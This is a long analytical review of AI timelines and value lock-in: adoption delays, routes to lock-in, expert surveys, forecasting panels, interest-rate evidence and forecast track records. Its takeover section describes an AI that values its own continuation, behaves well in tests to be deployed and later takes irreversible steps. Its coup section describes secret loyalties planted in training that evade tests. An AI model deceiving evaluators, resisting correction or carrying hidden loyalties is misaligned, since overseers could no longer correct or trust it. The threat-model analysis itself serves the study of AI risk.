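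Organisational change seems the easiest barrier to get around. Firms have knowledge that nobody has written down, and managers may resist a reorganisation that makes them redundant. But the manufacturers of the 1920s escaped their old layouts by building new plants, and a new company can avoid reorganising by starting with AI in most roles. It would still have to earn customers' trust and would need time to take business from established firms. In industries where a newcomer needs little capital, such as translation or bookkeeping, that could take a few years.

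Liability is harder to get around. An AI can write a hospital's plan for using AI, but it can't settle who pays when a diagnosis is wrong. Insurers want a record of claims before they set prices, and courts need actual cases, which take years to reach judgment. Until liability is settled, a cautious hospital will probably require a doctor to sign off on every decision, so patients will still have to wait for one.

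Regulation can impose the longest delays. Narayanan's example is clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Better AI could find more promising drugs, but researchers would still have to observe their effects on patients. But governments can shorten such procedures when they want to. In 2020, regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. When a rule protects an occupation or calms public fear, a better product doesn't remove the political reason for the rule. Organised opposition to AI could also make the rules stricter as AI improves.

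Countries will probably differ a lot in how quickly they adopt AI. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Sarma and colleagues cite, argues that in past technological revolutions the balance of power shifted more towards countries that could spread a new technology through their economies than towards those that invented it. A government that fears falling behind therefore has a reason to remove barriers to adoption, and its citizens may then have less time to adjust than people elsewhere.

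### What the 20-to-50-year range rests on

All the durations below come from historical records or surveys. Applying any of them to AI is an analogy.

| Change | Time it took | Main limit as a guide to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Electric motors go from first factory use to 78% of mechanical drive | 45 years | Much of it was probably a wait for cheap power |
| Energy-intensive factories near hydropower change their equipment and mix of jobs | under 10 years | Covers firms, not laws or values |
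| A technology goes from invention to use in the average country | 45 years | Chatbots reached most countries within months |
| American states adopt lasting accident compensation laws, from first to last | 37 years | Germany acted 27 years before the first state |
| Support for same-sex marriage in the United States rises from 27% to a majority | 15 years | Adults changed their minds |
| Postmaterialists draw level with materialists in Western Europe | about 35 years | Depended on older generations dying |

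The choice of examples also affects the range, because people study changes that were large and more or less ran their course. Including failed reforms, or habits that changed within a year, would make it much wider.

A minimum of 20 years looks too long for firms, because cheap and reliable AI could lead many of them to reorganise within about ten. A range of 20 to 50 years is reasonable for laws and for values that people form when young, although opinion on particular questions can change in 15. On these figures, students who reach senior posts at the end of 2041 would be too late to influence the way many firms first organise themselves around AI, but in time to influence much of the legislation.

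That holds only if the legislation can still be changed. In every case in the table, people kept the power to revise what they had done. Manufacturers could rebuild, states could amend their laws, and voters could change their minds again. These cases show how long adjustment takes when people keep that power, but not whether they would keep it with AI.

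## Theoretical arguments on how soon lock-in could follow

Nobody has ever permanently taken away people's power to revise their institutions, because rulers die, soldiers disobey, and rivals invade. For lock-in to happen, AI would have to remove most of these obstacles. Nobody has seen that happen, so any estimate of how soon lock-in could follow rests on argument. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this century may be the most important in history, concedes in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that lock-in is among the weakest parts of his case, and that the main discussion of it was "pretty hand-wavy."

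### How an institution could preserve its goals

*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most careful version of the argument. It treats a feature of the world as locked in once the range of its possible long-run outcomes has shrunk a great deal. Society can still change after that. For example, if one country comes to dominate the world, its government may look very different a century later, but many other futures will have become impossible.

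MacAskill, writing for Forethought, condenses the argument roughly as follows:

1. A dominant power writes down its goals, perhaps as a long constitution, and trains an AGI to understand them and want to enforce them.
2. It stores exact copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in many places.
3. The working copies go on learning. From time to time, the institution reloads an original to check that they still have the same goals.
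4. AI-run police and armies obey the constitution, and the AGI settles disputes about what it means.
5. If no revolt succeeds and no rival is strong enough to intervene, the arrangement can last for millions of years.

The safest premise is that information can be stored reliably. If three copies each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption, a majority vote among them fails about three times in a million, and adding more copies lowers the risk further.

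Training is much less certain, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI a complicated goal and be sure it has adopted it. Lock-in could still follow if training fails, because the institution might preserve a goal its founders never intended.

Checking for drift is also hard because identical minds share their blind spots, unlike disks in different cities, which get damaged independently. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 copies of a small language model, each with its own persona, discuss contested questions for ten rounds. Agents that saw only their own earlier replies lost 44% of their spread of opinion on average. When the agents read one another's replies, they ended with even less spread in 98 of 108 runs. Such a model is tiny compared with an AGI, but the problem may persist in larger models. Fadel and colleagues cite research on more than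 350 models in which the more accurate ones were especially likely to give the same wrong answer.

MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. But an AGI from 2040 might badly misjudge a dispute in 2140 about things that didn't exist when its training ended. The institution will make mistakes if that AGI has the final say, but its goals can drift if the AGI's better-informed descendants decide instead.

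The premises about enforcement and rivals are political. The simplest case is a single dominant power. Without one, a country could still build such an institution at home, or two countries could have AI systems enforce a treaty between them. The treaty would require each side to verify the actual goals of the other's military AI, which would take large advances in reading a model's goals from its weights.

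*AGI and Lock-in* is mainly about how long such an institution could last, so it says little about how soon one could exist. Copying weights takes minutes, but training the AGI reliably and gaining enough power to protect it would take far longer. MacAskill thinks a dominant power is reasonably likely to arise in the decades after AGI, and expects the relevant technologies to arrive over "just years or decades." A delay of 5 to 30 years seems plausible for a deliberate, openly built institution.

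### Entrenchment in stages

A ruler could achieve lock-in in stages. In what MacAskill calls *lock-in escape velocity*, a world government first makes itself secure for 10 years, then uses that time to become secure for another 20, and uses those 20 years to become secure for another 40.

Whether a government can keep power indefinitely depends on how its risk of losing power changes over time. At a constant risk of 1% a year, its chance of survival falls to one half after 69 years. If the risk is instead 10% per period, and the periods start at ten years and double in length each time, the chance is still 48% after seven periods, or 1,270 years. If the risk also halves each period, the chance never falls below about 81%. The government therefore has to remove threats faster than new ones appear. AI might help it do that, but would also help its opponents if they had it.

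On this view, people may lose control of the outcome long before anything looks permanent. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues similarly that the date that matters for risk from AI itself is when the people trying to reduce that risk can no longer do much about it, which may be years before anyone deploys superhuman AGI. The lock-in delay would then be negative. If TED-AI arrived in 2030 but the decisive mistake came in 2028, a planner who counted forward from 2030 would overestimate the time left to act.

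### AI takeover

An AI takeover is probably the fastest route to lock-in, because the AI seizing control would itself have superhuman abilities. *Here Are The Pathways*, a LessWrong post by a founder of Formation Research, a group that studies lock-in, gives the standard account. An AI comes to value staying in operation and acquiring resources, since these help with almost any goal. It behaves well in tests because it has learned that good behaviour leads to deployment. Once it has enough autonomy, it takes steps that people cannot easily undo.

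Each step in this scenario could fail. The AI might not develop such goals, testers might detect them, or several AIs with different goals might block one another. Even a hostile AI would at first depend on people to run power stations and make chips, which gives it a reason to wait and people a way to stop it. It might not have to wait long if it could pay or deceive enough workers, but if it needed its own robot workforce, factories would first have to build one.

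The point of no return could plausibly come a few months to five years after TED-AI, or even before it. Until then, people could still cut off the AI's access, retrain it or shut it down. Once the AI could defend and maintain its own hardware, people might no longer be able to reverse the outcome.

### A small group that seizes power

Coups have always needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, and officials have to keep collecting taxes and paying wages. If AI could do these jobs, a small group would no longer need their consent.

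Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). One of their concerns is *secret loyalties*, hidden goals that make an AI favour a particular person or group. In an example from *Here Are The Pathways*, someone with access to the training of a widely used system gives the system a secret loyalty. The system passes the usual tests because the loyalty affects its behaviour only in certain situations. After it has spread through critical infrastructure, the plotter uses it to take power and then suppresses opposition with AI surveillance. Researchers have already trained language models with hidden behaviours that are hard to detect in normal use.

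Seizing power might take days, but putting AI in charge of enough of the army, police and civil service would take longer. Armed forces usually buy equipment slowly, though a government that feared a rival's AI might hurry. A delay of one to ten years after TED-AI is plausible, but a plot could be well advanced before TED-AI arrived if governments had already widely adopted weaker systems.

In the early years the plotters might fall out, units that still relied on human soldiers might resist, or foreign governments might intervene. A dictator could also hand power back, but would face much less pressure than an elected leader to listen to critics. A coup in one country would lock in the world's future only if that country gained a decisive lead over the rest. MacAskill thinks even a small lead could become decisive, because capabilities would grow faster than exponentially. His argument depends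 on the disputed claim that AI research can keep accelerating without more chips.

### Early laws and design choices

Early decisions can also persist without anyone intending them to. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) distinguishes path dependence, in which past choices constrain present ones, from lock-in, in which a choice becomes hard to reverse. It suggests that decisions about whether to publish model weights are already shaping how the industry develops.

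Path dependence can make a choice expensive to reverse without locking it in, as long as someone keeps the power to reverse it. For decades, the rails on most tracks in the American South were five feet apart, and every new locomotive built to fit them made a change more expensive. In 1886 the railway companies agreed to change the spacing, and workers moved one rail on about 11,500 miles of line in roughly two days.

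An early AI rule is more dangerous when it gives its beneficiaries the means to defend it. If a law in 2030 let a few companies own unlimited AI workers, those companies might be rich enough by 2040 to block any amendment. MacAskill gives space settlement as an extreme example. If star systems are easy to defend, the first owners could keep them indefinitely, whether they bought them at auction or arrived first.

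AI can also preserve a rule by enforcing it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) warns that values encoded in the governance systems of 2026 could become "petrified" while people's moral views kept changing. For that to happen, people would have to lose the practical ability to amend the systems, since inconvenience alone would not be enough. Changing a law might also leave the values behind it intact. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) cites historical research that traces differences in values to institutions that vanished long ago.

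Some early commitments may be worth making. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026) points out that people can insure a house against lightning only before it strikes. Similarly, two countries that don't know which of them will win the race to AGI might both gain from promising to share the proceeds, but once one had won, it would have little reason to sign. Such a promise is valuable only if the winner can't break it, so the countries would deliberately lock something in before AGI arrived.

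Lock-in could plausibly take 5 to 30 years for laws and designs that people adopt without meaning them to last. Until then, people can reverse them by ordinary amendment, as they did with laws on industrial accidents.

### Gradual loss of human influence

Governments listen to citizens partly because they need their taxes, their work and sometimes their military service. If AI came to supply most of these, governments would have less reason to listen. Companies would likewise have less reason to consider workers or customers with little income. Jan Kulveit and colleagues called this process *gradual disempowerment* in 2025. Nobody has to seize power, and every step can look sensible. For example, a ministry might let AI draft its regulations because the drafts are better, and ten years later employ no one who could draft them.

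People could keep the vote throughout and still lose influence. Requiring a human signature may not help much, since people who supervise automated systems tend to defer to them, according to research cited in *Here Are The Pathways*. There may also be no single event for the public to react to. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists one such bad outcome, a "death by 1,000 cuts" in which many causes combine.

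This route depends on diffusion, so it could take 10 to 50 years. Voters could reverse it while people still owned much of the wealth and knew how to do the work, but reversal would become harder each year. The adjustment to AI might also look successful, with courts and schools adapting well, while the public slowly lost the power to change course.

### Whether AI narrows what people think

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to resist if AI also made people's opinions more alike. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) proposes a feedback loop that could do this. AI learns people's beliefs and repeats them back. Users take this as independent confirmation and become more confident, and the AI then learns from their increased confidence.

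Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 users who don't talk to one another. The AI gives each user's belief a weight of *λ*₁, and each user gives the AI's belief a weight of *λ*₂, where 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. Beliefs eventually settle on a falsehood if

**(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1**

The left side measures how much of a user's confidence returns to the users through the AI. That confidence is multiplied by *λ*₁ when it reaches the AI and by *λ*₂ when it returns to each of the *N* − 1 users. If the total that returns is greater than the original amount, the feedback grows every round and eventually outweighs new evidence. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for this to happen. Below the threshold, everyone converges on the truth.

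For a service with a hundred million users, the formula implies that lock-in would require almost no trust, which is a reason not to take it literally. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people may give each voice less weight as a group grows. The basic model also leaves out fact-checking and assumes that users never realise that the AI is repeating their own views.

In their simulation, 100 agents running on GPT-4.1-Nano consulted an "authority" that summarised the agents' own opinions. The agents debated four contested topics, including whether population decline is good for young people. On a scale from 0 to 1, their opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 on every topic. But agents that run on the same model tend to converge anyway, as the solo runs by Fadel and colleagues show. LLM agents are also a doubtful substitute for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled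 environments* (2026) paired each of 391 participants with an agent that had the same profile and saw the same comments, and found that the agents reproduced people's changes of mind poorly.

The evidence from real use is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The diversity of ideas related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages fell over time among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. The trend turned downward at all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. Among the heaviest users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of diversity after updates, but only two results were statistically significant.

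These messages show what people asked about, which may differ from what they believed. A new version might also have attracted different uses, and Qiu and colleagues say they aren't sure why diversity fell. A single year of data can't show whether diversity would have recovered.

Experiments with people support parts of the loop. Glickman and Sharot, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, asked participants whether a group of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad on average. Their answers were slightly biased, and an AI trained on them was more biased. New participants who saw the AI's answers then became more biased, which did not happen when people interacted only with other people. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports randomised trials in which language models made people's writing more alike and influenced the views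 they expressed. Neither result shows that people can't change their minds later.

A newer model, from Google DeepMind, concerns personal assistants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, assume that an assistant's picture of its user, built from past behaviour, pulls the user back towards old values. For one user and one assistant in steadily changing conditions, the user's values trail behind by

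**lag = v × (α + λ) / (λ × w)**

Here *v* is how fast conditions change, *α* is how strongly the assistant influences the user, *λ* is how fast the assistant updates its picture of the user, and *w* is how fast the user learns from experience. With the model's default values (*α* and *λ* at 0.1, *w* at 0.05), the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant has no influence. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag falls to 24 steps.

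Tomašev and colleagues call this a risk of value lock-in, but the lag in the formula is constant, so the user's values change as fast as conditions do, only later. In one simulation of a sudden shock, users with a strong pull (*α* of 0.5) were still far from the new conditions when the run ended 120 steps later. The equations for a single pair still imply a full recovery, with the gap eventually halving about every 90 steps if the other parameters are at their defaults. The model uses no human data and its steps have no length in days, so it can't be used to estimate how soon lock-in would follow. If assistants do work this way, they would make users take longer to adjust but wouldn't necessarily prevent them from adjusting.

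### Why earlier attempts at permanence failed

There is little historical support for expecting a regime to last forever. The Nazis promised a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years, and the Soviet Union lasted 69. Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity outlawed the Catholic Mass in 1559, but Parliament allowed Catholic worship again in 1791. Religions that claim eternal truths have survived far longer than most states, partly by reinterpreting those truths.

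Destroying an alternative has proved easier than preserving a system. MacAskill recounts how a crusade and later persecution wiped out Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France, by 1350. The Church that destroyed it has since changed a great deal, but Catharism has not returned. Permanent losses like this fit the definition of lock-in in *AGI and Lock-in*, even without an immortal ruler.

MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not guarantee that change will continue. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably but eventually settles. The strength of his reply depends on what caused the earlier changes and whether AI would remove those causes.

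Death is the cause of change that AI could weaken most. An AI ruler would not age, and medical advances might greatly extend human rulers' lives. People might also choose the values of the AI systems they create, and eventually those of their children. Values that now change mainly because younger generations replace older ones might then stop changing. The slowest part of the adjustment scenario depends on generational replacement, so these technologies could stop the adjustment as well as outpace it.

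AI would also weaken disobedience as a check on regimes. Many regimes have fallen when soldiers refused to shoot, but AI soldiers might never refuse. An institution could also detect drift in its values more easily if it could consult its original version, though the two versions might share blind spots.

Rival countries are a more durable obstacle to lock-in. Japan's Tokugawa rulers restricted foreign contact for more than two centuries and kept firm control at home, but in 1853 American warships arrived with technology Japan could not match. AI would strengthen such rulers at home without protecting them from another country with equally good AI. Competition would end only if one power came to dominate or if defence became so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving.

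The weakest part of the argument for early lock-in concerns shocks. TED-AI would arrive at the start of a burst of invention, long before the stage at which an advanced civilisation might predict epidemics and floods and have no major inventions left to disrupt it. The years just after its arrival might bring new weapons, new ideologies and sudden changes in wealth, any of which could topple a ruler. MacAskill notes that this danger would also give rulers a strong reason to set up surveillance quickly. On balance, the upheaval makes lock-in only a year after TED-AI look unlikely, except through an AI takeover or a well-prepared coup.

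### Adding the delay to the arrival date

The table combines two arrival dates for TED-AI with two lock-in delays, counting from December 2026 and treating each event as happening at the end of its year.

| TED-AI arrives | Lock-in delay | Window closes | Length of window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 1 year | 2029 | 3 years |
| 2028 | 10 years | 2038 | 12 years |
| 2038 | 1 year | 2039 | 13 years |
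| 2038 | 10 years | 2048 | 22 years |

Early arrival alone does not determine which scenario holds. If transformative AI arrives in 2028 and lock-in follows ten years later, people have almost as much time before lock-in as they would if AI arrived in 2038 and lock-in followed a year later. In the 2028 case, they would also spend most of that time with systems they could observe and use.

Even the 22-year window is barely long enough for the shortest adjustment, which takes 20 years. The full adjustment scenario is possible only if transformative AI arrives much later, lock-in takes much longer to follow, or none of the routes leads to lock-in.

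The arrival date and the delay may also be linked. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) expects a faster takeoff if AI fully automates AI research by 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. One reason is that improvements to software, which can happen fastest, will probably be automated before improvements to chips. Another is that if each improvement is hard to make, AI will arrive later and advance more slowly afterwards. A slower takeoff would give institutions more warning and make it harder for one group to gain a decisive lead. If so, the windows closing in 2029 and 2048 are more likely than they would be if the arrival date and the delay were independent. However, Kokotajlo suggests that accumulated computing power could make a late takeoff extremely fast.

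Students who would be ready at the end of 2041 have enough time only in the last row of the table. If TED-AI arrives in 2038, they need lock-in to come more than three years later, which is possible on several of the routes. If it arrives in 2028, they need a gap of more than thirteen years. A takeover or a successful coup would cause lock-in sooner than that, but a gradual loss of influence could take that long.

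## Surveys, panels and markets, and why forecasters disagree

Models and theory give arrival dates from 2027 to well past mid-century and lock-in delays from months to decades. To choose among them, a planner can ask what informed people expect or look at how investors use their money. Neither source gives a reliable date, but they show how far informed opinion has moved and how many knowledgeable people would be surprised by an early or a late date.

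### What AI researchers said in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, provided that nothing disrupted science. The survey took place in October 2023, two years before the final version of the paper came out.

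The 2047 figure combines many forecasts and doesn't represent a typical respondent's view. Each person gave a few points, such as the years by which they thought the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's points, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average crossed 50%. Some respondents expected HLMI within a few years, and others not for hundreds of years.

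| Year of survey | 50% chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2058 | 42 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The definitions vary a little, but the forecast date hardly moved for six years and then came forward by 13 years in a single year. Some forecasts moved later during the stable period. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports the 2019 survey, shows that people who had also answered in 2016 had, as a group, moved their date from 2062 to 2076. Anyone who had extrapolated from those three years would have expected forecasts to keep getting later.

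Researchers have also expected much nearer events to happen later than they did. One example in 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* is writing simple Python code. In 2022, researchers thought AI would take until about 2027 to do this, and models were doing it within about a year.

The 2023 survey is now mainly of historical interest. AI Impacts, which runs the series, has since published a round from December 2024, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Even those answers are two years old and came before most of the progress that forecasters are now arguing about.

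### Every task or every occupation

The 69-year gap between the median forecasts for HLMI and full automation of labour probably has more to do with the wording of the questions than with AI. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) set the same standard in both questions, but applied it to every task for HLMI and every occupation for full automation. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on LessWrong, notes that an occupation is itself a complicated task, so full automation should arrive no later than HLMI. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the two groups of respondents should have held similar views.

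Respondents to the questionnaire were told to consider the feasibility of full automation, not its adoption, and to ignore cases such as jury service, where being human is itself the qualification. These instructions don't support Sarma and colleagues' suggestion that the date for full automation is later because it requires economic deployment as well as capability. Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asks whether respondents really expect the world to carry on for two generations after AI becomes better than people at everything, including AI research.

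The question about occupations may have made people think harder. "Every task" could bring to mind a list of tests, while a surgeon's job suggests nervous patients, unusual anatomy and hospital politics. The answers about AI researchers are just as hard to reconcile with the rest. According to 80,000 Hours, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Yet the combined answers gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027.

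Smaller changes of wording also affect forecasts. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would reach a certain probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen within a certain number of years. The second form tends to produce later dates, and Sarma and colleagues estimate that such framings shift forecasts by 10 to 15 years. AI Impacts keeps all the versions in its surveys for this reason, as its *FAQ* explains.

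In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) combined the answers about tasks with those about occupations and got a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. These figures seem to reflect what the surveyed researchers believed in 2023 more fairly than 2047 alone, though the researchers had probably not thought about the question for long.

### A panel that answers repeatedly

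The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel called LEAP. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes its 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting geopolitical events, answer the same questions. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

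The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's forecasts for AGI, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026. To count as AGI, a system on sale had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

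The condition is easy to overlook. Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the experts' overall probability doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

Panellists were also predicting when more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after the capability arrives. The Forecasting Research Institute had trouble with this kind of question in the first wave. It asked what share of the panel would later choose a slow, moderate or rapid scenario as the best description of progress, and reported the answers as if they were the probabilities of those scenarios. The two can differ a lot, since someone who is nearly certain of moderate progress may still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. After readers objected, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing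 LEAP*.

Some of the panel's nearer forecasts already look too slow. The median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings away from that, so AI would reach it in October 2026 if the horizon doubles every four months, or in February 2027 if it doubles every seven. Experts who said 2030 were in effect predicting a sharp slowdown, though some of them may not have made this calculation.

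The panel's estimate of AI's importance has also risen. On a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, experts gave on average a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture, and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The last two add up to 35%, well above the roughly 20% they gave to AGI by 2039. Either at least some experts expect an enormous impact from systems that fall short of the panel's definition of AGI, or the two sets of answers are inconsistent.

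The panel's next wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, was about catastrophes and cybercrime. It therefore did not update the spring dates, which predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

### Forecasting sites

On Metaculus, a website that combines probability forecasts from its users, the expected date for AGI moved from around 2070 in 2020 to around 2030 in 2025. Sarma and colleagues found a shift of the same size even for questions that require robotics. Samotsvety, a smaller group of experienced forecasters, also moved its forecast earlier, but by less. In 2023, Future Matters reported, the group gave a 10% chance of AGI by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2041.

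People choose whether to forecast on Metaculus, and many of them read the same newsletters and look at one another's numbers. The site's median may be a good summary of what an attentive community thinks, but the forecasts behind it are not independent. The median's shift from 50 years to five in so short a time is also a reason to doubt the current figure, because at least one of the two medians must be badly wrong.

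The meaning of a "long" timeline has changed too. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner observes in an essay that people with "long" timelines now often mean 10 or 20 years, the range that people with short timelines used to give.

### What interest rates imply

Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be more honest than survey answers. In early 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that long-term interest rates contain a forecast of transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. Lenders would then demand a higher return. In the standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

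**r = ρ + θ × g + δ**

where *ρ* is people's impatience, *g* is the growth of consumption, *θ* is how quickly extra income loses its value to them, and *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction. Good AI would raise *g* and disastrous AI would raise *δ*. Rates at the time were not high, so, in Future Matters' summary, either transformative AI was further off than many people in the AI safety community believed, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

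The strength of this evidence depends on how confident investors would have to be before rates moved. Suppose *θ* is 1 and consumption normally grows by 2% a year. If investors were certain that growth would jump to 20% a year after 15 years, the rate on a 30-year bond would be about 9 percentage points higher. If they gave the jump a 20% chance, the rate would be only about 0.7 points higher. A payment is worth little to people who have become very rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the futures in which growth doesn't jump. A 20% chance of extinction before the bond matures would also add about 0.7 points.

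Government borrowing or a change in inflation risk can easily move rates that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth, but they don't rule out a one-in-five chance of it, which is enough to change a funder's plans.

In a later test, from 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields tended to fall and stay lower for weeks. In a model like the one above, that means investors either lowered their expectations of growth or came to see extreme outcomes, good or bad, as less likely. The result deserves some caution because there were few releases and central banks were moving rates in the same years. Still, one would expect yields to have risen if each release had persuaded bondholders that transformation was near.

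Investment in data centres seems to support a different conclusion, and Sarma and colleagues count it among the more informative signals because the investors are informed and stand to lose money. But a data centre can pay for itself even if AI becomes only a very profitable ordinary product, so the spending is strong evidence that investors expect AI to sell but weak evidence that they expect it to transform the world.

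### How forecasts have done since early 2025

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, compared his forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. He had made some of them in March 2025 and others as a member of LEAP.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
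| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
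| AI solves an open problem of Millennium Prize standing | AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd thinks superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies overestimated it slightly, since what they said would happen in six months tended to take six to 18. *AI 2027* expected most developments too early but underestimated revenue. In its scenario, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd's own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion across the leading companies by the end of 2026, may be too high.

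The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The researchers' median date for AI solving such a problem was about 30 years away, but AI solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, within two years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by December 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such progress. He made his prediction in July 2025, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus dismissed it as "pure fantasy."

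Todd gives two reasons for his misses. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low scores. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, so a model that has doubled a tiny score may soon make a very large jump.

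Other scorekeepers have reached nearly the opposite verdict. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five prominent predictions by September and counted four as misses, all for being too early. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks what it calls the loudest predictions, which tends to exclude predictions of little change, and bold predictions with near dates are also the first to come due. Five cases chosen this way are very weak evidence about forecasters in general, but they are a fair sample of the predictions that reach newspapers, and they fit Todd's finding that company leaders' predictions tend to be somewhat early.

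### From 18 months to 20 years

A good record over 18 months covers less than a tenth of the period of a 20-year forecast. The questions in Todd's comparison also amount to roughly one test, because a single cause, the faster trend since 2024, probably explains most of the errors. A forecaster who guessed that trend correctly would do well on every question in the table, but could still be wrong about what happens when computing power gets scarce or when firms have to reorganise.

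Most of the questions concerned what AI can do or how well it sells. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on output or employment in the wider economy by now. The record therefore supports the view that people have underestimated AI's capabilities but not how fast those capabilities change society. This is some evidence for the combination of early capability and slow social change, at least so far.

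Ignoring the record would still be a mistake. Someone who thought in 2024 that AI was 30 years from solving a famous open problem misjudged the technology, and any date for AGI that rested on the same view should move. How far it should move depends on the person's other beliefs, which vary among forecasters. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace the disagreement to whether current methods are enough, how fast AI spreads, and how fast takeoff would be.

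### Whether current methods are enough

On one view, companies can reach AGI by doing more of what they do now: larger training runs, more reinforcement learning, more time for models to think, and better tools for agents. Todd predicted in March 2025 that all four would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further that year, predicting "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

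Sceptics of short timelines think current AI lacks something important. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to give a median of 2032 for AI that could learn on the job as easily as a person in any white-collar work. Today's models mostly start each assignment afresh, which limits their usefulness however capable they are. According to Mowshowitz, Patel now expects superintelligence, a harder milestone, by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Erdil's forecast had moved earlier since 2023, so the sceptics have been narrowing the disagreement on this question.

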